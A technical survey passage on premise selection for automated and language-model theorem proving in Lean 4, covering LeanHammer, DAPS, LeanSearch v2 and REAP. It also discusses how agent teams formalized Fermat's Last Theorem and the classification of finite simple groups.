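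LeanHammer fails on 66.7% of the theorems with premises selected by LeanPremise, and on 57.0% with ground-truth premises. By this measure, poor premise selection causes only about 15% of the failures (9.7 of the 66.7 percentage points).

That calculation assumes that LeanHammer can use the ground-truth premises to prove every theorem it can prove with LeanPremise. If it can prove some theorems only with LeanPremise's suggestions, then the ground-truth premises must make more than 9.7% of the theorems newly provable to reach the same total, and premise selection causes more than one failure in seven. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much the two sets of proved theorems overlap.

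Almost all the theorems LeanHammer proves have human proofs of one or two lines, and few of those proofs use more than eight premises. This is also true when LeanHammer is given the ground-truth premises, so selecting exactly the premises the human author used would still leave it a tool for filling small gaps. Mathlib's authors compress their proofs heavily, though, so a one-line proof can be hard to find.

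### Theorems that need other premises than the human ones

Further tests by Zhu and colleagues, on theorems from the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, give direct evidence that human premises are not always the best ones for LeanHammer. Without the external prover, LeanHammer proved 39.4% of the theorems with LeanPremise's suggestions and only 30.3% with the human premises. The percentages fit 13 and 10 theorems out of 33, so the size of the difference means little, but LeanHammer could prove at least three theorems only with premises the human author had not used, or with a different selection of premises.

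This can happen for several reasons. The library may contain a lemma that gives the result in one step, which the author overlooked or didn't need. The author may also have used a lemma to rewrite part of the goal. Aesop's premise rules can only apply a lemma to the whole goal, and a differently worded one may suit that better. The definition of the ground truth also matters. When Zhu and colleagues extracted premises by a cruder method, the ground-truth proof rate without the external prover rose from 30.8% to 31.2%, although it fell in all the other versions.

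The 43.0% is therefore a useful reference point, but a selector that looked for any premises LeanHammer can use, instead of imitating people, might exceed it. The combination of LeanPremise and MePo supports this idea. Together they proved 37.6% of the Mathlib theorems, 4.3 points more than LeanPremise alone, although MePo's recall is much lower. Some of the increase comes from having a second attempt, but MePo must also have supplied usable premises that LeanPremise ranked too low, as it did for MaSh in Isabelle.

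### Suggestions that do harm

ReProver's suggestions reduced the full pipeline's proof rate from 16.9% to 12.0%, so LeanHammer would have done better with no suggestions. The separate versions show where the damage occurs:

| Version of LeanHammer | No premises | ReProver's premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External prover only | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Aesop and external prover, no premise rules | 16.9% | 20.5% |
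| Aesop with premise rules only | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Full pipeline | 16.9% | 12.0% |

The same suggestions improve results when they go only to the external prover but worsen them when they become Aesop rules. This is probably because a rule for an irrelevant premise can apply to many goals and create several new ones each time. The search tree then grows until time runs out, before Aesop reaches a proof that it would have found with its own rules. Irrelevant premises also hinder Zipperposition, but it proves so little without any premises that they can prevent fewer of those proofs.

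This is not a fair test of ReProver itself, because its language model can ignore a bad suggestion, while Aesop tries it.

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, met the same difficulty inside `grind`, a built-in Lean tactic that combines equational reasoning, lemma instantiation and case splits. A learned rule for choosing the next step usually helped with some proofs but broke others, for a net gain close to zero. They therefore ran the ordinary `grind` first and used the learned rule only if `grind` failed, so that no existing proof was lost. One such rule then proved five theorems on which `grind` had run out of time. LeanHammer could use the same safeguard by trying Aesop without suggestions first, though this would add some time whenever that first attempt failed.

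### Projects outside Mathlib

Held-out Mathlib theorems often have close relatives in the training data. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested LeanPremise, still trained only on Mathlib, on six other projects. These are the rates for the full pipeline:

| Project | Subject | No premises | LeanPremise | Ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carleson | Fourier series | 0% | 0% | 7.1% |
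| ConNF | a set theory called New Foundations | 10.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| FLT | Fermat's Last Theorem | 27.3% | 36.4% | 39.4% |
| Foundation | mathematical logic | 38.0% | 38.0% | 40.0% |
| HepLean | high-energy physics | 8.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Seymour | matroids | 6.0% | 24.0% | 34.0% |
| Average | | 14.9% | 20.7% | 26.1% |

Zhu and colleagues entered 0% for Carleson as a lower bound, not a measurement, because the software hit an unexpected error on that project.

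The other projects differ widely. On Seymour, LeanPremise quadrupled the proof rate. On Foundation it added nothing, but even the ground-truth premises added only two points. Selection failed most clearly on HepLean, where LeanPremise gained only two of a possible twelve points.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that LeanPremise works as well on new projects as on Mathlib, because it reaches 79.4% of the ground-truth rate on the new projects and 73.5% on Mathlib. These ratios include theorems that need no suggested premises. Counting only the gain over having no premises, LeanPremise achieves 52% of the possible gain on the new projects and 55% on Mathlib with the same pipeline. The conclusion therefore holds on average, but results differ widely between projects.

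### Where the attempts fail

Zhu and colleagues also recorded the stage at which each failed attempt on the Mathlib test ended, but only for the version without Aesop, in which the goal goes straight to the external prover.

| Outcome | Ground truth | LeanPremise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean-auto could not translate the problem | 21.7% | 26.7% |
| Zipperposition found no proof | 43.6% | 50.4% |
| Duper could not reconstruct the proof | 1.6% | 1.2% |
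| Other error | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Proved | 33.1% | 21.3% |

Reconstruction is almost never the problem. With ground-truth premises, Duper rebuilt about 95% of the proofs that Zipperposition found.

Performance drops by 11.8 points when LeanPremise replaces the ground truth, and extra translation failures account for 5.0 of those points. The theorems are the same in both columns, so the suggested premises must be responsible. A single premise can make translation fail if it uses a Lean feature that Lean-auto does not support. A selector trained on human proofs doesn't learn to avoid such premises, because people can use them without trouble. Some of the loss that seems to come from missing lemmas is therefore due to unusable ones, and a hammer might recover part of it by dropping them and trying again.

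The largest group is the 43.6% of theorems that Lean-auto could translate but Zipperposition could not prove from the ground-truth premises. Some of these need induction. For example, to prove that 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² for all n, one shows that the equation holds for n = 0 and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Giving Zipperposition more lemmas about sums does not make it set up that argument. Other theorems need arithmetic that Zipperposition doesn't have built in, or depend on a definition that Lean-auto did not unfold. Zhu and colleagues did not count these cases separately.

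Newer tools have reduced some of these gaps. For arithmetic, *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) compares Lean tools based on SMT solvers (automated provers with built-in procedures for numbers and other data) or similar methods. QuerySMT did best on problems about integers and natural numbers, followed by `grind`, which Zhu and colleagues propose adding to LeanHammer.

*crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) extended the translation instead. It can translate functions that take other functions as arguments into a solver's simpler logic, and users can add translations for their own definitions. On 754 goals, mostly from software verification projects, it produced 693 proofs that Lean's kernel accepted, compared with 641 for `grind`. The user has to supply the lemmas, and the method does not cover functions with dependent types.

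The evaluation of Vampire-Hammer is by far the largest test of proof search with the right lemmas. Bodingbauer and Kovács gave the tool the premises of the original proof for each of 196,083 Mathlib theorems, with 10 seconds per theorem. It proved 96,289 of them, or 49.1%. Vampire-Hammer and five other Lean tools, including Aesop, Duper and `grind`, together proved 124,854, or 63.7%. Vampire-Hammer was the only one to prove 21,158 of these.

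On this test, 36.3% of the theorems remained unproved with the right lemmas, compared with 57.0% for LeanHammer. The two figures come from different sets of theorems and different time limits. The tools could also use lemmas that Mathlib marks for automatic use, which occasionally include an earlier theorem equivalent to the goal. Even so, the result suggests that many of LeanHammer's failures were due to its provers. If so, missing lemmas will cause a growing share of failures as provers improve. Nobody has measured this yet, because Vampire-Hammer has no selector of its own. Bodingbauer and Kovács name LeanHammer's selector as one they could add.

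### Premise selection in Lean itself

Lean now has a standard interface through which any tactic can get lemmas from any selector. Lean 4.26 (2025) introduced the name "library suggestions" for premise selection, a term few users know. A user can write `grind +suggestions`, and Lean passes the selector's lemmas to `grind`, which silently ignores any it can't use. The simplifier has a similar option, and Lean 4.27 (2026) added one for `solve_by_elim`, a tactic that chains lemmas. The command `try?` runs several tactics, some of them with suggestions, and proposes a line such as `grind only [X, Y, Z]`. This line names the lemmas, so the finished proof does not depend on the selector returning the same lemmas later.

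Lean's documentation defines a selector as a function that takes a goal and a request and returns a list of lemma names. Each name comes with a score, meant as the probability that the lemma should be used, and may carry a flag, such as one for applying an equation from right to left. The request specifies how many lemmas to return and which tactic will receive them. A selector can therefore return different lemmas to different tactics, which could prevent the sort of harm that ReProver's suggestions did to Aesop. One filter already withholds lemmas from `grind` if they come from files whose authors chose by hand which lemmas `grind` should use.

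Lean's built-in selector does not learn from proofs. By default, it combines theorems from the current file with results from Sine Qua Non, an algorithm Voronkov helped develop. Sine Qua Non links each lemma to the rarest symbols in its statement. It starts with the symbols in the goal and collects the lemmas linked to them, then the lemmas linked to the symbols in those, and so on. According to Lean's *Sine Qua Non premise selection* page, the implementation still needs tuning and evaluation. Lean's version of MePo has the same note.

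Users can install LeanPremise in place of the default. According to the documentation of LeanHammer's *premise-selection* package, the first call in a file can take 10 to 20 seconds, because Lean has to write out all the lemmas that the server does not already have. After a server restart, it can take about two minutes. The server accepts only a limited number of new lemmas, for example 8,192, and prioritizes those from the current file. A large project can exceed this limit, and the omitted lemmas may be ones required for a proof. People who do not want to send unpublished lemmas to a public server can run their own. The package can also fall back on MePo if the server is unavailable, or alternate between the two rankings, an idea taken from Isabelle's MeSh.

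Since Lean 4.33 (2026), `try?` can also run automatically wherever a proof is missing, although this is off by default. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, plans further work on `grind` and on `bv_decide`, a tactic for bit strings, between September 2026 and February 2027. When these tactics fail, it wants them to do so quickly and explain why. It also wants them to work well for AI agents, which are becoming major users of both. The plan does not include a hammer or a learned selector.

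## Retrieval for language models that write proofs: DAPS and LeanSearch v2

LeanHammer's external prover can use only the lemmas it receives. A language model can also use lemmas it learned in training, so it may gain little from a selector.

Language models can often rely on their memory of the library because most references go to a small part of it. In the version of Mathlib that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed, the most-used 10% of definitions and theorems receive about 56% of all references. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanSearch v2* that strong agents (language models that run tools in a loop) can also make up for a poor search engine by rephrasing their queries, or do without one by proving the results they need themselves.

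But a model can't have learned lemmas that people added after its training, or those that exist only in a private project. It is also likely to fail to recall rare ones. Reproving these lemmas takes time and makes proofs longer, and Mathlib's maintainers discourage duplicates. ReProver, a much weaker model than today's, gained only three or four percentage points from retrieval. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of retrieval ranged from a small loss to five times as many proofs.

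### Similar statements and useful ones

A lemma can be essential to a proof without resembling the theorem. Gao and colleagues give the example that for every prime p, the polynomial (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible, meaning that it does not factor into smaller polynomials with integer coefficients. The usual textbook proof makes a substitution and applies a test called Eisenstein's criterion. A much shorter Lean proof combines three library lemmas:

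- `geom_sum_mul` states that (1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹)(x − 1) = xⁿ − 1, so the quotient is 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹.
- `cyclotomic_prime` identifies this sum as the p-th cyclotomic polynomial.
- `cyclotomic.irreducible` states that cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible.

The theorem does not mention cyclotomic polynomials, so a search for similar statements will probably miss the last two lemmas.

In *TheoremGraph*, Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise each Lean declaration (a definition or theorem) in one sentence, then embedded the summaries with a general-purpose model. Ranking by cosine similarity placed only 16% of the required premises among the first 100 suggestions, a measure called recall@100. They then trained a query head, an extra layer that processes the query, on records of which declarations depend on which. This raised recall@100 to 54%.

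Improving a search engine that finds similar statements can make it worse at finding premises. To help users look up a particular concept, Kurgan and colleagues added declaration names to the index, had a language model rephrase queries, and made the search follow links between declarations. These changes raised recall@10 for such lookups from 58.6% to 77.5%, but lowered it for the key lemmas of a proof from 22.4% to 16.5%.

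### DAPS: learning from the dependency graph

Chen and colleagues built their selector, DAPS, around the links between declarations. Their graph of Mathlib has about 275,000 nodes and 6.5 million links, each leading from a declaration to another that its statement or proof uses. The links are distributed very unevenly. On average, a theorem uses 27 other declarations and is used by 5, while a class (Lean's term for a kind of structure, such as a ring) uses 4 and is used by 348.

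To embed a candidate premise, DAPS first processes its text, including the name, statement and proof. It then randomly samples up to 300 of the candidate's neighbours in the graph, up to two links away in either direction, and a small network selects the 64 that seem most informative. DAPS combines their embeddings with each neighbour's type, distance from the candidate and number of incoming and outgoing links to produce a single embedding for the candidate. It compares this with the goal's embedding by cosine similarity, as other selectors do.

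The neighbours help most when a premise is rarely used. On files left out of training, DAPS placed the least-used premises among its first 32 suggestions 50.1% of the time, compared with 39.4% for LeanHammer's selector. For the most-used premises, the figures were 91.6% and 89.3%.

DAPS also trains on all the premises of a proof together. If P is the set of correct premises for a goal, N the set of wrong ones, and s_p the similarity between the goal and premise p, the loss is

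L = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p in P} ln [ exp(s_p/τ) / Σ_{q in P or N} exp(s_q/τ) ]

The correct premises split a single total, so the loss is lowest when their shares are equal. Suppose a goal has two correct premises and one wrong one, which has 1% of the total. If the correct premises have 49.5% each, the loss is 0.70. If one has 98% and the other 1%, the loss rises to 2.31. LeanPremise's training leaves the other correct premise out of the total, so its average loss would rise only from 0.02 to 0.35. Training therefore pushes DAPS more strongly to rank all the correct premises high, and a proof needs all of them.

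DAPS reached a recall@16 of 78.7% on the files left out of training, compared with 67.3% for LeanHammer's selector, which Chen and colleagues had retrained on the same data. Chen and colleagues also tested DAPS on 53 formalization projects with blueprints, which are human-readable plans that list statements and their dependencies. After further training on part of this material, DAPS reached 42.2% on the rest, compared with 31.4% for LeanHammer's selector.

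It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the graph. Removing the graph features lowers DAPS's recall@32 on the left-out files from 89.3% to 43.9%, but LeanHammer's text-only selector reaches 77.8%, so the reduced version of DAPS is a poor example of what text alone can do. *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean* (2025), by Job Petrovčič and colleagues, describes an earlier selector that combines text with a graph neural network. It reports better results than text-based selectors but acknowledges that the training method, and not the graph, may be responsible.

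The test on Mathlib may also be too easy for DAPS. A premise's neighbours include the theorems that use it, so the graph can reveal the answer unless the test theorem's own links are removed. Chen and colleagues do not mention removing them when they describe the sampling and the test sets. Their test on competition problems avoids this difficulty because those problems are not in the graph. On that test, DAPS had a recall@16 of 13.8%, and no other selector exceeded 2%.

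### Why better recall added so few proofs

Chen and colleagues then gave the first 16 suggestions to two language models that write a whole proof at once. They tested the models on the 244 competition problems in the test half of miniF2F, with four attempts at each problem. The recall figures below come from the separate tests described above.

| Source of premises | Recall@16, left-out files | Recall@16, competition problems | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
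| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 6.7% | 0.2% | 51.8% | 47.7% |
| MePo | 8.0% | 0.5% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| ReProver's retriever | 32.3% | 0.8% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| LeanHammer's selector | 67.3% | 2.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| DAPS | 78.7% | 13.8% | 54.0% | 49.1% |

DAPS raised Goedel-Prover's success rate by 4.1 percentage points, or about ten problems, and DeepSeek-Prover's by less than one point. Recall on library theorems barely predicts these results. Goedel-Prover did better with the Qwen3 embeddings, which had the lowest recall, than with LeanHammer's selector, which slightly reduced its success rate.

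Recall on competition problems is more relevant to miniF2F, and even DAPS misses most of the premises for those problems. Its precision and recall together imply that these proofs have about 30 recorded dependencies each, so a perfect list of 16 would cover only about half. Many of the 30 are probably facts that Lean's arithmetic tactics look up automatically, and suggesting such facts doesn't help. A model can often solve a school-level inequality by choosing the right tactic, without naming any lemma.

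The models weren't trained to use premise lists either, so Chen and colleagues think the gains are probably a lower bound. But some of the gain may not come from the lemmas. With a single attempt per problem, every selector improved both models, even the selectors with almost no recall on competition problems. The prompts also differed slightly, since only the one with premises included an instruction not to use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

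Extra attempts can partly replace suggestions. For DeepSeek-Prover, the benefit of DAPS shrank from 4.0 points with one attempt to 0.8 with four. A frontier model that can revise its proof many times may therefore gain even less on problems of this kind. But results from an 8-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to harder mathematics, where a frontier model might recognise how to use an unfamiliar lemma that the smaller one would ignore.

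Chen and colleagues did test larger general-purpose models, but on proofs in ordinary language. All four models' proofs received higher grades with DAPS's suggestions than with those of three other retrieval systems. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 48.7 with DAPS and 46.1 with the next best system. These results only compare retrieval systems, so they don't show whether the models would have done as well with no lemmas.

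### LeanSearch v2: finding lemmas for a whole proof

LeanSearch v2 searches for the lemmas on which an entire proof depends. A language model sketches a possible proof, then an ordinary search engine looks for a lemma to support each step. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding lemmas that don't resemble the theorem. For example, the query "cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible" resembles `cyclotomic.irreducible`, even though the theorem about (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) does not.

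The search engine searches plain-English descriptions of Mathlib's declarations. A language model wrote these in order of dependency, so that it could read the descriptions of the notions a declaration uses before describing that declaration. For each query, the engine uses embeddings to pick 50 candidates and then reranks them, much as Magnushammer does.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an outline of the proof, with a search query for each step.
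2. The search engine returns candidates for each query.
3. Another model, Kimi K2, discards those that do not help with the step, even if this leaves none.
4. Claude judges whether the remaining lemmas can support the outline. If not, it explains which steps failed and revises the outline, up to three times.

The third step matters because an empty result can show that Mathlib lacks the lemma a proof step requires, so the model should try another route. Gao and colleagues tested the procedure on 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib. Claude accepted an outline for 46 of them, 29 without revision.

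Finally, LeanSearch v2 merges the lists for the different steps. A lemma in place i of a list gets 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. LeanSearch v2 adds up each lemma's points from all the lists. A lemma that comes second for two steps therefore gets 1.26 points and ranks above one that comes first for a single step.

For each of the 69 theorems, experts had listed the key lemmas and grouped interchangeable ones, giving about three groups per theorem. LeanSearch v2 found a lemma from 46.1% of the groups within its first ten suggestions, and covered every group for 30.4% of the theorems. The best competing system, DIVER, found 38.0% of the groups. LeanPremise found only 4.8%, although its recall@32 on ordinary Mathlib theorems is above 70%. The two tasks are very different. LeanPremise takes only the formal goal as input and was trained to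 find all the premises of a proof, including minor ones, whereas the experts listed only the main mathematical steps of fairly difficult theorems.

To test whether better retrieval leads to more proofs, Gao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a proof and revise it up to eight times using Lean's error messages, changing only the retrieval system between runs. They used FATE-H, a set of 100 problems in graduate-level algebra, and 50 of the recent Mathlib theorems, all added more than six months after the end of Claude's training data.

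| Retrieval system | FATE-H, solved out of 100 | Recent Mathlib theorems, solved out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 2 |
| LeanStateSearch | 7 | 3 |
| LeanFinder | 12 | 5 |
| LeanSearch v2, search engine only | 14 | 5 |
| INF-X-Retriever | 16 | 5 |
| LeanSearch v2, full procedure | 20 | 7 |

Retrieval made a far larger difference here than on miniF2F. The full procedure gave Claude the proof outline as well as the lemmas, so the outline may account for some of the increase from 4 to 20, but it can't account for most of it, because INF-X-Retriever raised the number to 16 without one. The better systems differ little, particularly on the Mathlib theorems, where the best and second best are only two proofs apart.

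Claude could not search for lemmas itself in this test, and eight revisions are few by the standards of current agents. An agent with more time might have proved some of the missing lemmas or found them in another way. Gao and colleagues leave open how LeanSearch v2 would affect such agents.

### Replacing the selector in Reap

In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the selector in a prover that works one tactic at a time. Their model, Reaper-1, has only 1.7 billion parameters. It proposes six tactics for each goal and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program runs the tactics in Lean and uses the estimates to choose which goal to work on next. A separately trained selector, PS-2, supplies eight lemmas for each new goal.

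With up to 32 searches per problem, Reaper-1 solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, or 79.9%. Wang and colleagues then replaced the learned selector, PS-2, with each of Lean's two built-in selectors, without retraining Reaper-1. It solved 185 problems with Sine Qua Non, a simple method that follows rare symbols, and 165 with MePo. Some of PS-2's advantage may come from Reaper-1 having trained with its suggestions.

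The experiment compares three selectors but does not show how Reaper-1 would do without lemmas. MePo's poor result could therefore mean that the model needs better lemmas, or that bad suggestions mislead it, as ReProver's misled Aesop in LeanHammer.

Reaper-1 used more of the suggestions as training progressed. On problems that all versions solved, the share of steps that cited a suggested lemma rose from 7.8% to 19.5% during the last stage of training. The median length of a step also grew from 23 characters to 66, so each step had more room for a citation. Choosing lemmas took only about 9% of the neural networks' total running time, so even a modest benefit could justify the time spent.

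### Stronger models with search switched on and off

Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026), in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, compared five models with and without library search. Each model had up to 32 attempts at a problem and saw Lean's error messages after each failure. Across the 488 miniF2F problems, search never increased the number of proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the five, solved 365 problems without search and 359 with it.

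The search method was crude. It looked for declarations whose names began with certain words, and it supplied the results only before the first attempt. The result is therefore weak evidence about learned selectors, as Nabi and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a collection of 364 basic theorems and definitions with explanations of how these are related. With this collection, the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover solved 14 more problems, but Claude solved seven fewer.

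Different information did help with different problems. When Nabi and colleagues divided Claude's 32 attempts equally among four settings (no help, library search, the explained collection, and both), it solved 370 problems, five more than when it made all 32 without help. An agent could therefore try a problem from memory first and search only if it gets stuck.

The contrast with LeanSearch v2 has at least two plausible causes. Gao and colleagues used much better search, and their problems depend more on specialised parts of the library. Sonnet 4.6 already solved three quarters of the miniF2F problems from memory, whereas Sonnet 4.5 solved only 4% of those in FATE-H. Deciding between them would require testing the same model and search engine on both kinds of problem. miniF2F is no longer suitable for testing the best systems this way, since Nabi and colleagues report that the code agent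 Leanstral 1.5 has saturated it.

Kurgan and colleagues also compared results with and without search, but for writing theorem statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to translate descriptions of 24 new Mathlib theorems into Lean, using an older version of the library. It wrote 5 correct statements without help, 6 with a text-search tool, 8 with a list of retrieved lemmas, and 8 with both. With the list, Claude wrote about 14,000 tokens (units of text) and made 68 tool calls, compared with 52,000 tokens and 275 calls with the search tool. Because the test covered only 24 theorems, the reduction in tokens and tool calls is better evidence for retrieval than the three additional correct statements.

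### Search as a tool

In many recent systems, the model decides when to search and what to look for. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a version of Goedel-Prover trained to call LeanSearch with a query in ordinary language before it writes a proof. *h1* (2026) gives an agent a tool that searches Mathlib's source files for exact text, which can also find examples of how a lemma is used. The agent is warned that a problem may rely on libraries other than Mathlib and is instructed to look up any name it doesn't recognise.

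After a proof fails, *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) has a model read the attempt and Lean's error message, then write five different search queries. If Lean reports an unknown lemma name, the model describes the fact that the lemma was meant to state. If the types do not match, it searches for a version of the lemma with the right types. The model must also consider whether a lemma is missing at all, since a spelling or indentation mistake can produce a similar error.

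Searching by the form of a statement is useful when an agent knows what result it needs but not its name in the library. Loogle, a search engine for Lean, accepts patterns such as `_ * (_ ^ _)`, which matches any product whose second factor is a power. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a "library scout" agent uses Loogle, text search and the web to find existing lemmas for the other agents, so that they don't formalize the same result twice. Such searches become more important as teams of agents build large libraries of their own, with many lemmas that were not in any model's training data.

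## Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups: proofs written by teams of agents

In 2026, two companies announced Lean proofs written by teams of agents. Each proof was many times longer than Mathlib. Mathlib lacked much of the mathematics the agents needed, so they had to write hundreds of thousands of new lemmas and keep track of which ones they had already written.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is an integer greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize it since 2024, with funding until 2029. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents finished a proof in 11 days, generating about six billion output tokens. The proof is about 13 million lines long. People occasionally suggested priorities,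 but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The second theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite collections of symmetries. Every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The human proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

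### How the agents divided the work

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is by contradiction. A solution to the equation would give an unusual elliptic curve, a kind of curve defined by a cubic equation. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with many symmetries. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then leads to a modular form of a type that does not exist. The agents proved each step only in the limited form this argument needs.

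Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to the Prove2Me platform, which stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain the method with a theorem about the n-dimensional hypercube, which has 2ⁿ corners. If someone picks more than half of the corners, at least one of them has edges to √n or more of the others picked. Hao Huang's proof combines three lemmas:

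- **Eigenvalues:** a certain symmetric matrix has an entry of 1 or −1 for each pair of corners joined by an edge and 0 elsewhere. Half of its 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n.
- **Interlacing:** if someone keeps only m rows of a symmetric N × N matrix and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (N − m + 1)-th largest of the original.
- **Degree bound:** the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is at most the largest number of neighbours that any corner has.

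With N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, N − m + 1 = 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the interlacing lemma gives an eigenvalue of at least √n. The degree bound then implies that some corner has at least √n neighbours.

An agent can submit this argument before anyone has proved the lemmas. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them, and each unproved lemma becomes a separate task that another agent can take on without compiling the rest. Once agents have proved all the lemmas, the platform marks the theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after submission, so a proof of a lemma still fits the argument that uses it.

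A false lemma blocks everything that depends on it, so agents usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and in one of them an agent reports approving a false lemma on the last day. It had relied on an argument for one case, and another agent found a counterexample by computing that case. Such a mistake wastes time but can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel would never accept a proof of the lemma.

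Axiom gave its agents a plan with 108 milestones (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that the work was split further into about 380 tasks. The published sources for the proof contained errors. Axiom lists 34 places where the formal proof had to depart noticeably from the published one. In the most serious case, a step in a 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49), and the team proved a new theorem to get around it.

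### How agents found earlier results

Every theorem on Prove2Me has a plain-language description, and agents search these descriptions, much as LeanSearch v2 searches descriptions of Mathlib. They are instructed to search before submitting a statement and to reuse an existing theorem if there is one. Contributors also earn credit when other proofs import a statement they proposed. Chen and colleagues do not explain how the search ranks its results, and they list finding the right theorem in a growing collection as an open research problem.

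Search can also fail when two agents state the same lemma in incompatible ways, so that neither agent can use the other's version in its proof. The person in charge of a Prove2Me project can therefore choose one official version of each of the most important lemmas.

Anthropic says the descriptions made the proof simpler, but it reports no run without them for comparison and does not explain how the agents searched Mathlib. Axiom's project page maps the milestones and their sources but does not describe how its agents looked for lemmas. More is known about FormaTheoria, which a team led from Tsinghua University used to prove four of the theorems leading to the classification. According to 韩's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), the system works out a prerequisite once for all the tasks that share it and records failed approaches so that agents don't repeat them.

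### Did the agents prove again what they could not find?

Strong agents might not need a selector if, as Gao and colleagues point out, they can prove the lemmas they fail to find. The large amount of repetition in the Fermat proof seems to support this idea. Claude assessed the proof at Anthropic's request about two weeks after the run and found that about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines in these files are exact copies of declarations found elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

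Much of this repetition probably comes from the way Prove2Me stores proofs. The final proof uses 29,511 shared theorems, which any agent could import. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas, or 18 per shared theorem, which are local to their files. To use a local lemma from another file, an agent had to copy it or prove it again. An exact copy of a long proof suggests that the agent already had the text. An exact copy of a short lemma is weaker evidence, since the same model could easily write the same three lines twice.

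When an agent failed to find an existing lemma and proved it again, the new version would often be worded differently. These figures do not count such duplicates, so they don't measure how often search failed.

The length of the proof does not settle the question either. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are generated boilerplate. Removing these and the exact copies leaves roughly eight million, about three times the length of Mathlib. Much of this covers theory that Mathlib lacked, such as modular curves and their Jacobians. Some individual proofs are very long, including one of 7,300 lines, and over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. Anthropic does not compare these with human proofs of the same results, so it is unclear how many lines a better search would have saved. For the classification, Cureton and colleagues report 2.05 million declarations but no figure for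 duplication.

The excerpts from the agents' reasoning provide more direct evidence, although Anthropic and Claude chose them because they were interesting. On the tenth day, Claude was treating a statement about the coefficients of certain power series as a fairly large task. A reviewing agent pointed out that it followed in a few lines from two lemmas the agents had already proved, which Claude had overlooked. The same day, Claude took just over two hours to finish a step that another agent had expected to take weeks, mainly because one of Claude's own earlier proofs contained the hard part. Finding an existing result saved a lot of work in both cases.

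Agents also changed their plans when a lemma was missing. On the ninth day, Claude thought of an elegant argument that required counting the zeros of a function on a circle. The platform had a theorem that the number of zeros is finite, but none that gave the exact number. Claude judged that proving one would take too much work and went back to its earlier plan. The agents did prove some things repeatedly, but the lemmas already available still affected which proofs they attempted.

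Repetition makes the finished proof harder to maintain. When Anthropic moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. Many of the theorems are also too specialised for general use, so a premise selector searching this library would find versions of Ribet's and Wiles's theorems that have little use beyond Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

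In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), Buzzard set out four questions to ask about a proof that someone says Lean has checked. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. His example is a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

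Nobody can prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author adds a condition that no number can satisfy, the theorem holds trivially and Lean accepts the proof. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their sources.

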